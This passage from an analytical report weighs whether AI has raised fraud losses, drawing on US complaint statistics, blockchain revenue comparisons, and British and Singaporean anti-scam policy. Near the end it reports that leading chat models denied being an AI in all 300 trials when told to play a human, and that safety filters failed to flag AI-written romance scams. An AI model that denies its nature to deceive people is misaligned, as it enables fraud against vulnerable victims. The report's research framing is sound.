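| Tech and customer support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |

AI-related romance complaints report lower average losses than other romance complaints, which would be unlikely if AI were making romance scammers much more persuasive. But these averages are sensitive to individual large losses. A single theft of $5 million would raise the average for 135 complaints by $37,000. People who have lost a lot of money may also write longer complaints and so be more likely to mention AI, which would raise the AI-related average even if AI had no effect on losses.

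The large share of investment fraud is hard to interpret for the same reason. AI may be more useful for investment scams because they involve so much conversation. Or victims of these scams may mention AI more often, since fake trading platforms often claim to use it and victims may have seen a celebrity deepfake.

### Losses rose fastest before ChatGPT

The FBI has only one year of data on AI-related complaints, which can't show a trend, but figures for total losses go back much further. The table combines figures from the FBI, the FTC's statement to Congress and, for 2019, the article *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*. The FTC's figure for 2020 is calculated from its statement that losses have risen by nearly 430% since then.

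| Year | Losses reported to the FTC | Losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.9 billion | |
| 2020 | about $3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2021 | over $6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 (ChatGPT released on 30 November) | nearly $9 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | just over $10 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $15.9 billion | $20.9 billion |

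The FBI passes complaints on to the FTC's database, so the two columns are not independent.

Losses reported to the FTC more than quadrupled in the three years before ChatGPT's release and grew by more than three-quarters in the three years after it. The increase was roughly $7 billion in each period, and LLMs did not cause the first one.

The timing of the growth within the second period fits an effect of AI a little better. Growth in the FTC's figures slowed to between 10% and 20% in 2023, then rose to 25% in 2024 and 27% in 2025. Insiders described AI use from mid-2024 onwards to Gressel and colleagues. But the FBI's figures rose by 33% in 2024 and only 26% in 2025, when scammers presumably used AI more.

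Measuring AI's effect requires knowing how much fraud there would have been without it, and past growth is not a reliable way to estimate that. If losses had stayed at their 2022 level without AI, it would be responsible for the whole $7 billion increase since then. If they had kept growing as fast as they did from 2020 to 2022, they would have passed $45 billion by 2025, and AI would seem to have prevented most fraud. Neither assumption is believable, and the data aren't enough to determine where between them the true figure lies.

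### More victims or bigger losses?

Reported losses are the product of three numbers:

total losses = reports × share of reports with a loss × average loss

According to the FTC (2025), the number of fraud reports stayed at about 2.6 million in 2024, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. The average loss can be calculated from these figures and the total amount lost.

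| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud reports | 2.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Share that reported a loss | 27% | 38% |
| People who reported a loss | about 700,000 | about 990,000 |
| Average loss | about $14,200 | about $12,700 |
| Total | $10.0 billion | $12.5 billion |

So the whole increase in 2024 came from more people losing money, and the average loss actually fell by about 11%.

The 38% is a share of the people who file reports, not of everyone whom scammers approach, so its rise doesn't establish that scammers became more convincing. Hardly anyone reports every suspicious text message. The share would have risen in the same way if people had stopped reporting scams that hadn't fooled them and more victims had come forward. The number of victims may also have increased, but either more attempts or more convincing ones could have caused that.

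In 2025 the number of reports rose to 3 million, but part of the increase may come from how the FTC collects them. The FTC began getting reports from courts and added more toll road agencies, for a total of 44 toll sources in 34 states, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). Reports of scammers posing as government bodies rose by 40% that year, which the FTC attributes partly to fake messages about unpaid tolls. Many such reports add little to the losses, since about four in five reports of imposter scams involved no loss, according to Quartz (2026). Even so, losses per report rose by about 10%.

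The FTC attributes the growth in reported losses since 2020 mainly to a sharp increase in the number of people losing $100,000 or more. Reported losses to investment scams reached $7.9 billion in 2025, up from $5.7 billion in 2024. These scams made up about half of all reported losses in 2025 and roughly two-thirds of that year's growth. Losses to imposter scams, where a cloned voice would help most, have nearly tripled since 2020, while total losses have risen more than fivefold.

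If AI makes fraud cheaper and therefore more common, scams that need a lot of conversation should grow rapidly, as investment fraud has. There should also be more victims with less money, and the FBI's figures for cryptocurrency investment fraud show some sign of this. Complaints rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by only 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%, to around $117,000.

The fall has other possible explanations. Since 2024 the FBI has been contacting people in the middle of these scams, which reduces their losses if the scam is stopped early. But it had notified just over 8,000 victims in total, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026), while complaints rose by about 20,000 in 2025 alone, so the notifications can explain only part of the fall. Greater awareness may also have led more people with modest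 losses to complain.

Older people's losses don't fit the prediction. Among complainants aged 60 and over, investment fraud complaints rose by 79% in 2025 and losses by 92%, so the average loss per complaint rose by 7%, to about $208,000. Scammers may be reaching more people with modest savings while also taking more from retired people with large savings. Average losses alone don't show whether this is happening or whether the mix of people who complain has changed.

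### What else changed

Cryptocurrency lets a victim send their life savings abroad in minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment. It was involved in 18% of complaints to the FBI in 2025 but 54% of losses. Cryptocurrency could explain much of the growth in losses since 2019, but it can't by itself explain the increase in 2025, because losses involving cryptocurrency rose by 22% that year while total losses rose by 26%.

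Scammers' use of social media grew over the same period. The FTC found that reported losses to scams that began there rose eightfold between 2020 and 2025.

Fast payments also help scammers keep what they steal. In 2024, people reported losing more money through bank transfers and cryptocurrency than through all other methods combined. Gallup found that 42% of victims who sent the money themselves used payment apps, the most common method, and that victims recovered nothing in two-thirds of all scams. Neither source measures how much the spread of these payments has added to losses.

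Changes in reporting could have a large effect on reported losses because few victims complain. If the share who do rose from the 4.8% that the FTC cites to 6%, reported losses would rise by 25%, as much as they did in 2024, even if the number of scams stayed the same.

Some official statistics have changed too abruptly to be good measures of crime. People aged 60 and over made 2,856 phishing complaints to the FBI in 2023, 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Phishing was already very common in 2023, so AI is a less likely explanation for this seventeenfold rise than toll scams and changes in how people file complaints or how the FBI classifies them.

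Seto Bagdoyan of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that the government has no common definition of scams and no single estimate of how many people lose money to them. Bagdoyan (2026) adds in *Consumer Protection* that the FBI rejected a recommendation to help produce such an estimate.

Even with perfect measurements of the other causes of fraud, subtracting their effects wouldn't isolate AI's contribution, because a single theft can depend on several causes at once. If a scammer uses AI to write a fake investor's social media posts and then takes payment in cryptocurrency, the theft may have needed AI, social media and cryptocurrency.

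### Scammers who buy AI tools earn more

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has compared scam operations directly. Some scammers pay for face-swapping software, deepfakes and LLMs in cryptocurrency, often from Chinese-language sellers on Telegram. Because blockchains are public, Chainalysis can see these purchases and also the money coming in from victims. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, gave the results to a US Senate committee:

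| | Linked to AI sellers | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average incoming transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven, who leads the company's research on cyber threats, concludes that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for operations linked to AI sellers and $133 for the others. This check is rough because it divides a median by an average, and one victim may make many transfers, but it doesn't suggest that the operations linked to AI sellers get more money from each payment.

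The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the result as 4.5 times the revenue on about nine times the activity, and infers that scammers are "reaching more people and converting more of them". The transfer data can't show this because they cover only the people who paid, not everyone the scammers approached. An operation that contacted nine times as many people at the same success rate would also get nine times as many transfers.

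A bigger problem is that richer operations may buy more tools. A large scam operation has the money, technicians and number of victims to justify subscribing to face-swapping software, while somebody working alone may not.

An example with invented numbers shows that this could produce the whole difference. Suppose large operations earn $4 million each and small ones $400,000, and AI has no effect on either. If 78% of the AI buyers are large, the buyers average about $3.2 million in revenue. If only 9% of the other operations are large, those average about $720,000. Chainalysis found almost exactly these averages.

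Other figures in the same testimony make this explanation more likely. Operations that bought phishing kits (ready-made packages for creating fake websites) took in 688 times as much money as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took in 238 times as much. It is much more plausible that large operations buy all of these things than that a phishing kit is about 150 times as powerful as AI, as the figures would imply if they measured the tools' effects.

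Chainalysis can also connect a large operation to an AI seller more easily, because an operation with 35 incoming transfers a day leaves many more traces than one with four. The comparison group must also include many AI users, since a scammer who pays for ChatGPT by credit card or uses the free version has no visible link to an AI seller. If AI does raise revenue, these hidden users would make its effect look smaller, while the selection of large operations makes it look bigger. The error from selection is probably greater, given the figures for phishing kits and bulk accounts.

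Total revenue doesn't show a dramatic effect either. Chainalysis estimates that scammers worldwide received over $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each of the past five years, including 2021 and 2022, when most scammers had no good LLM. It had identified at least $14 billion for 2025 and expected that figure to pass $17 billion as it traced more payments. If AI multiplied an operation's revenue by 4.5 and a large share of operations had adopted it since 2022, the total should have grown far more, unless AI users were mostly taking victims from other scammers, as in the commons model.

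US losses reported to the FTC rose by about 160% between 2021 and 2025. The blockchain totals, which don't depend on victims coming forward, rose much less. The comparison is rough because the blockchain totals cover the whole world and only one form of payment, but part of the US increase may come from more reporting or from scammers focusing more on Americans.

### Data that could isolate AI's effect

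Chainalysis could probably make a much better comparison with the data it has by following the same operations over time. Suppose a group of scam operations earns $100,000 a month each before buying AI tools and $150,000 afterwards. Over the same months, similar operations that won't buy the tools until a year later go from $100,000 to $130,000. The $30,000 increase that both groups share can't be due to the purchase, so AI's effect is at most $20,000 a month. It could be smaller if operations buy AI when they are about to expand anyway.

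Sudden losses of access to AI would make a cleaner test, because scammers don't choose when OpenAI bans their accounts. If a banned network's income falls compared with that of similar networks and recovers once it finds another AI model, AI was probably increasing its income. OpenAI knows the dates of the bans and Chainalysis can often see the income, so the two companies would have to combine their records.

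Payments during Chinese New Year offer another test, though Chainalysis doesn't propose it. Burns Koven reports that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped during the seven-day public holiday, presumably because many of the people who run them take time off. AI can keep chatting through the holiday, so if it takes over more of that work, the drop should become smaller each year, provided that someone is still working to collect the money.

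Official complaints would be more useful if the FBI recorded why a victim thinks AI was involved. A recording that an expert has examined is much better evidence than a suspicion, and complaints about fake AI investment products belong in a separate category. Gallup already asks how often people encounter attempted scams (41% said at least once a day) and how much they lost. Repeating the same questions every year could show whether attempts, victims or losses per victim were growing. Neither change would identify frauds in which the victim didn't notice the use of AI.

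Only the scammers' own records can show how many people said no. Police who raid a compound sometimes seize computers and phones, and the chats on them could show how many people the workers approached, how many replied, how many paid and how much. If the workers had pasted text from an AI into some of these conversations and not others, researchers could compare the two groups within the same operation, with the same managers, scripts and fake trading site. They would still need to check whether workers saved the AI for their most promising targets.

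## What limits fraud besides the cost and quality of persuasion?

Before a scammer can persuade anyone, the message has to reach the target through an account or phone number that nobody has blocked. After the victim agrees to pay, the bank has to release the payment, and the criminals have to move the money where it can't be recovered. If one of these steps is the main limit on fraud, cheaper or better persuasion won't raise losses much.

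A barrier that stops a fixed share of fraud reduces the total but not the percentage increase from AI, while a shortage of something fraudsters need, such as bank accounts, can cancel that increase. Suppose victims are ready to send a gang $1 million a month, and AI raises that to $2 million. If banks stop half of these payments, the gang's income still doubles, from $500,000 to $1 million. But if the gang has only enough bank accounts to receive $1 million a month, its income stays at $1 million.

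### Getting past filters

Email filters block some fraud attempts, though each blocked message costs the scammer almost nothing. At the university where Bethany and colleagues ran their experiment, filters stopped about 95% of attacks. If AI varied the wording enough to get 10% through instead of 5%, twice as many people would see the messages.

Phone networks seem to filter scams less than email providers do. In an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, the software engineer Goregaokar notes that criminals can fake the number a call appears to come from. The host, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about the financial industry, wishes phone companies were at least as good as email providers at stopping probable scams. Criminals don't need AI to fake a number, but AI makes the call that follows cheaper.

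### Accounts and phone numbers

Banning an account hurts a scammer more if the scammer paid to set it up. Suppose a scammer pays $80 for the identity documents behind a dating profile, in line with the prices that Gressel and colleagues reported, and the profile contacts 400 people before the platform removes it. The documents then cost 20 cents per target, five times what an AI-tailored email cost in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues. If the platform removes the profile after 100 contacts, they cost 80 cents per target. As AI makes conversation cheaper, accounts make up more of a scammer's costs, and quick bans do more damage to profits.

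Scammers still seem able to replace the lines they lose. Singapore's police disrupted more than 47,000 mobile lines and 37,500 WhatsApp lines in the first half of 2026, according to Chua's *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (2026). That is about five lines for every scam reported, although the police may have cut off many of the lines before anyone lost money.

AI can supply a profile picture, a life story or a forged passport, but it can't issue a SIM card. Criminals can also take over other people's accounts. Muncaster reports in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (2026) that account takeover and identity fraud drove filings to Britain's National Fraud Database above 220,000 in the first half of 2026, a record for a first half. We can't tell from the number of filings how much AI contributed.

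### Getting the victim's bank to release the money

Banks are fairly good at stopping payments that the customer didn't make. British financial firms prevented £810.5 million of this unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026 and failed to prevent £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). They therefore stopped about 70% of it by value. The share was almost the same in 2025, based on figures from UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade association. These figures show no sign that AI is helping criminals get more of these thefts through.

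Authorised push payment (APP) fraud is harder to stop because the scammer tricks the account holder into making the transfer, so the customer, password and device are all genuine. In Singapore, eight in ten scam victims sent the money themselves.

A bank can ask questions before it releases a payment, but McKenzie says scammers coach their victims on the right answers. Many customers making legitimate payments also resent the questions. Banks also can't refuse all payments to new recipients, since people often need to pay strangers, for example to fix a car. Faster payments make the problem worse because they give victims less time to have second thoughts. A transfer through the older American ACH system can be recalled for several days, while the money from an instant payment may be gone in minutes.

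Scammers spend time coaching victims on what to tell their banks, and AI could reduce that time, though nobody seems to have measured this. A hold that delays every suspicious payment, whatever the customer says, would be harder to get past with coaching, but an AI could keep reassuring the victim until the hold ended.

### Cashing out

In bank fraud, the thief usually needs a money mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on. Florêncio and Herley argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that mules, rather than stolen passwords, were the bottleneck.

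They start from the fact that banks can reverse most unauthorised transfers. Suppose a thief sends $5,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $500, which McKenzie describes as a typical 10% cut, and sends $4,500 abroad by an irreversible method. When the bank discovers the theft, it takes the $5,000 back from the mule. The victim loses nothing, and the mule loses $4,500. A gang with a thousand stolen passwords and three mules therefore gains very little from a better phishing email.

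But recruiting mules also takes persuasion. McKenzie describes gangs that contact people they have already robbed, pose as the investigator on the case and offer them work-from-home jobs moving money. If AI can find and convince victims more cheaply, it can probably do the same with mules, which would ease the shortage.

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) provides the best-known evidence that payment is a bottleneck. It traced spam adverts for medicines, fake luxury goods and software through to the sale, using test purchases to identify the banks that processed the card payments. A handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the spam-advertised products. Spammers could replace a lost web address quickly and cheaply, but finding another bank willing to process the payments was much harder.

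But that figure is for shops. Their customers expected goods and paid by card, so the sellers needed a bank that would accept them as merchants. Someone who persuades a victim to transfer money doesn't need such a bank.

Cryptocurrency has loosened the limit much further. Banks can't reverse the payments, and anyone can create a new wallet for free, so a gang can't run out of places to receive money. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. With that much capacity, a shortage of mules is unlikely to still be holding back romance-baiting.

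Fraud payments are now easiest to stop at the exchanges where people buy cryptocurrency and where criminals sell it. Police can also trace payments on public blockchains to find victims who are still sending money. Singapore Police Force's *Third Joint Operation By Police And Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2026) describes an operation that found more than 130 victims this way and prevented over $2.9 million in potential losses, or roughly $22,000 per victim.

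Older ways of cashing out persist alongside cryptocurrency. McKenzie points out that a gift card is designed to move $500, but a hundred of them can move $50,000. None of these methods needs AI. Cryptocurrency has probably done more than AI to relax the limit on cashing out, and that has left more room for AI to increase losses.

### Did Britain's refund rule reduce fraud?

Countries have responded to scams in different ways while the same AI models spread everywhere, so their losses offer a rough test.

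| | UK, losses to APP fraud | Singapore, losses to scams |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £485 million | S$661 million |
| 2023 | £460 million | S$652 million |
| 2024 | just over £450 million as first published | S$1.11 billion |
| 2025 | £576 million | S$913 million |
| First half of 2026 | £316 million | S$411 million |

The British figures come from UK Finance and the Singaporean ones from the police. UK Finance puts the rise in 2025 at 19%, which implies it has since revised the 2024 figure to about £484 million.

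In October 2024 Britain began requiring banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms share the cost. The rule doesn't cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found that in the first 18 months victims got back 88% of the money lost to scams the rule covers. A refund leaves the criminals with the money, so the rule can reduce fraud only by giving firms a reason to stop fraudulent payments.

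The rule seems to have worked, even though losses rose sharply in 2025. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator behind the rule commissioned, found that losses in the main domestic transfer system were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. That is a saving of £73 million a year, while firms' extra costs were between £44 million and £56 million.

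Both findings can be true because the two sources date fraud differently. UK Finance dates a case by when the bank closes it, and Frontier Economics by when the victim paid. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to be discovered, in which case many of those in the 2025 figures began before the rule took effect.

Delay can't explain everything, though. In the first half of 2026, APP cases were 25% higher than a year before. About 69% of them were purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, and most buyers presumably notice that within weeks. Frontier Economics had already seen the number of scam payments rise again in mid-2025, mainly among smaller scams.

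The best evidence that the rule had some effect comes from comparing firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. The rule gave the worst performers the most to lose, so they should have improved the most if it worked. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, but the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, a gap that is hard to explain by bad luck alone.

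Frontier Economics couldn't separate the rule's effect from everything else that changed, because there was no group of similar firms without the rule. It also couldn't assess investment fraud, since too few of the recent cases had come to light. That is a serious gap for the question about AI, because investment fraud made up 38% of APP losses in 2025 and often depends on the long conversations that AI makes cheaper.

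Some of the fraud may have moved to other types of payment. Losses on international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of that increase came from scammers avoiding the rule, it would offset more than half of the £73 million. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule, and Frontier Economics' main estimate includes many of them.

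According to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, UK Finance attributes the rise in 2025 partly to AI, which it says created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals. That is plausible, but a rise in closed cases can't establish it. Losses to people posing as a bank, the police or another organisation fell by 12% in the same year, which would be odd if AI were making every kind of lie more convincing. Frontier Economics suspects that AI would have increased fraud without the rule, but says it can't tell by how much.

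### Singapore's losses fell while AI improved

Scam and cybercrime cases in Singapore more than tripled between the first half of 2021 and the first half of 2024, from 8,977 to 28,625, then fell to 22,476 in the first half of 2025 (Singapore Police Force, *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, 2025). Over the whole of 2025, scam cases fell by 27.6% (The Online Citizen, *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease*, 2026). Losses to business email compromise also dropped significantly (Malay Mail, 2026), although AI should make those emails easier to write.

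The decline continued in 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that cases with losses of S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5%. The police attribute the decline to orders requiring Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams, new limits on the services available to people linked to scams, and a system for disrupting scammers' accounts and websites. The authorities can also restrict the bank accounts of victims who refuse to believe they are being scammed. Singapore relies less than Britain on making banks pay. Its loss-sharing rule covers certain phishing scams but not payments that victims authorised themselves.

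Nobody has separated the effects of these measures, but comparing types of scam gives some indication. The orders to Apple, Google and Meta were meant to stop scammers posing as officials. Losses to those scams fell from S$126.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$90.8 million a year later, according to Fintech News Singapore. Over the same period, losses to investment scams, which depend more on winning trust, rose from S$145.4 million to S$169.8 million.

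This is weak evidence. Cases of official impersonation had more than doubled in 2025, so they may simply have fallen back from a peak. The police have also reclassified some cases, which raised total losses for the first half of 2025 from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million. Investment losses that year may have been higher than first reported, which would shrink or erase the increase since then.

Scams also changed form. In 2025, scammers posing as investigators pressed victims to withdraw cash, buy gold bars or hand over valuables in person. Sending someone to collect gold costs more and risks an arrest, so criminals would hardly bother if bank transfers were easy. Marketing-Interactive's *eCommerce scams surge in SG* (2026) reports that online shopping scams rose by 19.3% in the first half of 2026 but cost victims only about S$8.3 million in total.

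Australia's losses fell too, from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, by the National Anti-Scam Centre's count. The centre opened in July 2023 to help banks, phone companies and platforms share information. The law that gives those companies duties to prevent scams didn't pass Parliament until February 2025, so it can't explain the earlier fall.

Falling losses in two countries show that better AI doesn't make rising losses inevitable, and they make it harder to blame AI alone where losses have grown. AI may still have had an effect in those two countries, because losses might have fallen further without it.

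### Can AI catch scams?

AI can detect many phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails as suspicious and none of the legitimate ones.

Oddly, the model caught only 81% of the 53 ordinary phishing emails that the researchers had taken from online databases. Those ten misses were its only ones in the whole test. It caught all nine phishing emails written by human experts and all 301 written by AI. But most of the AI-written emails came from the researchers' own tool, and 250 of them addressed invented people, so a criminal's emails may look different.

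The false-alarm result is even less certain, because it comes from 18 emails and the true rate could still be around 15%. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because most email is legitimate. If 100 of every 10,000 emails are phishing, a filter that catches 97% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 97 correct warnings and 495 false ones, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

Friendly conversation is much harder to police. Gressel and colleagues tested three safety filters on 250 AI-generated romance-baiting chats, and none of the filters ever detected the scam. One flagged 18.8% of the chats, but always for an innocent remark, such as a joke it misclassified as harassment. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter, caught 97.6% of fake tax demands, so it could detect a scam when the messages contained threats and mentioned money.

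The other two filters missed every type of scam in the test, but they are designed to detect abusive language, so their failure is little evidence of what a purpose-built detector could do. Gressel and colleagues recommend detectors that check whole conversations for patterns such as quick intimacy followed by talk of investments. These detectors would need access to private chats, many of which are on encrypted apps.

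Software on the target's side could avoid that problem. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) describes an AI assistant that predicts what a scammer would write next and shows the prediction to the user. If the stranger then writes something very similar, the user has a reason to be suspicious. The assistant improved people's ability to recognise scams, especially job scams, but the people most at risk were often the least willing to accept help from an AI.

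British banks reported using behavioural analytics, payment holds, specialist staff and customer warnings to stop more APP fraud. The fall in losses that Frontier Economics found reflects all of these together, so it can't show how much AI contributed.

### What each view means for policy

If AI merely makes fraud cheaper, taking it away from scammers would cut their profits without saving victims any money. Stopping payments would save victims money whether or not the scam used AI. If Britain's refund rule caused the whole 21% fall in losses, perfect safeguards on AI models would match it only if AI had raised losses by more than about 27%. Safeguards that removed half of AI's contribution would match it only if AI had raised losses by more than 70%.

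Criminals can also download models and strip out their safeguards. McKenzie expects downloadable models to trail the leading ones by three to six months, and Goregaokar thinks older models are already good enough for many scams. Restrictions on the leading models may therefore delay fraud more than they prevent it. Still, Hughes and colleagues found in their forum study that even imperfect safeguards made misuse troublesome enough to put many people off.

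If cheaper fraud means more fraud, governments should try to raise the cost per target again. Limiting AI models, removing fake profiles sooner and making it harder to register phone numbers in bulk can all do that. The companies best placed to act often don't pay for the losses. In the first half of 2026, 58% of Britain's APP cases started on online platforms, yet only payment firms have to refund victims. UK Finance has an obvious interest in wanting technology and phone companies to contribute, but a platform that pays nothing when its users lose money has less reason to reject a scammer's adverts. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data by the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use.

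Safeguards matter most if AI persuades better than people do. Scammers would lose much of that advantage if models refused to pose as humans, since people feel less close to a partner they know is an AI. But the three leading models that Gressel and colleagues tested denied being an AI in all 300 trials when told to play a human.

More persuasive scammers would also change which payment controls work. A warning or a question from the bank relies on the victim's judgement, which the scammer has spent weeks influencing. A daily limit or a compulsory delay does not depend on that judgement, but it also obstructs legitimate large payments, such as those for a house.
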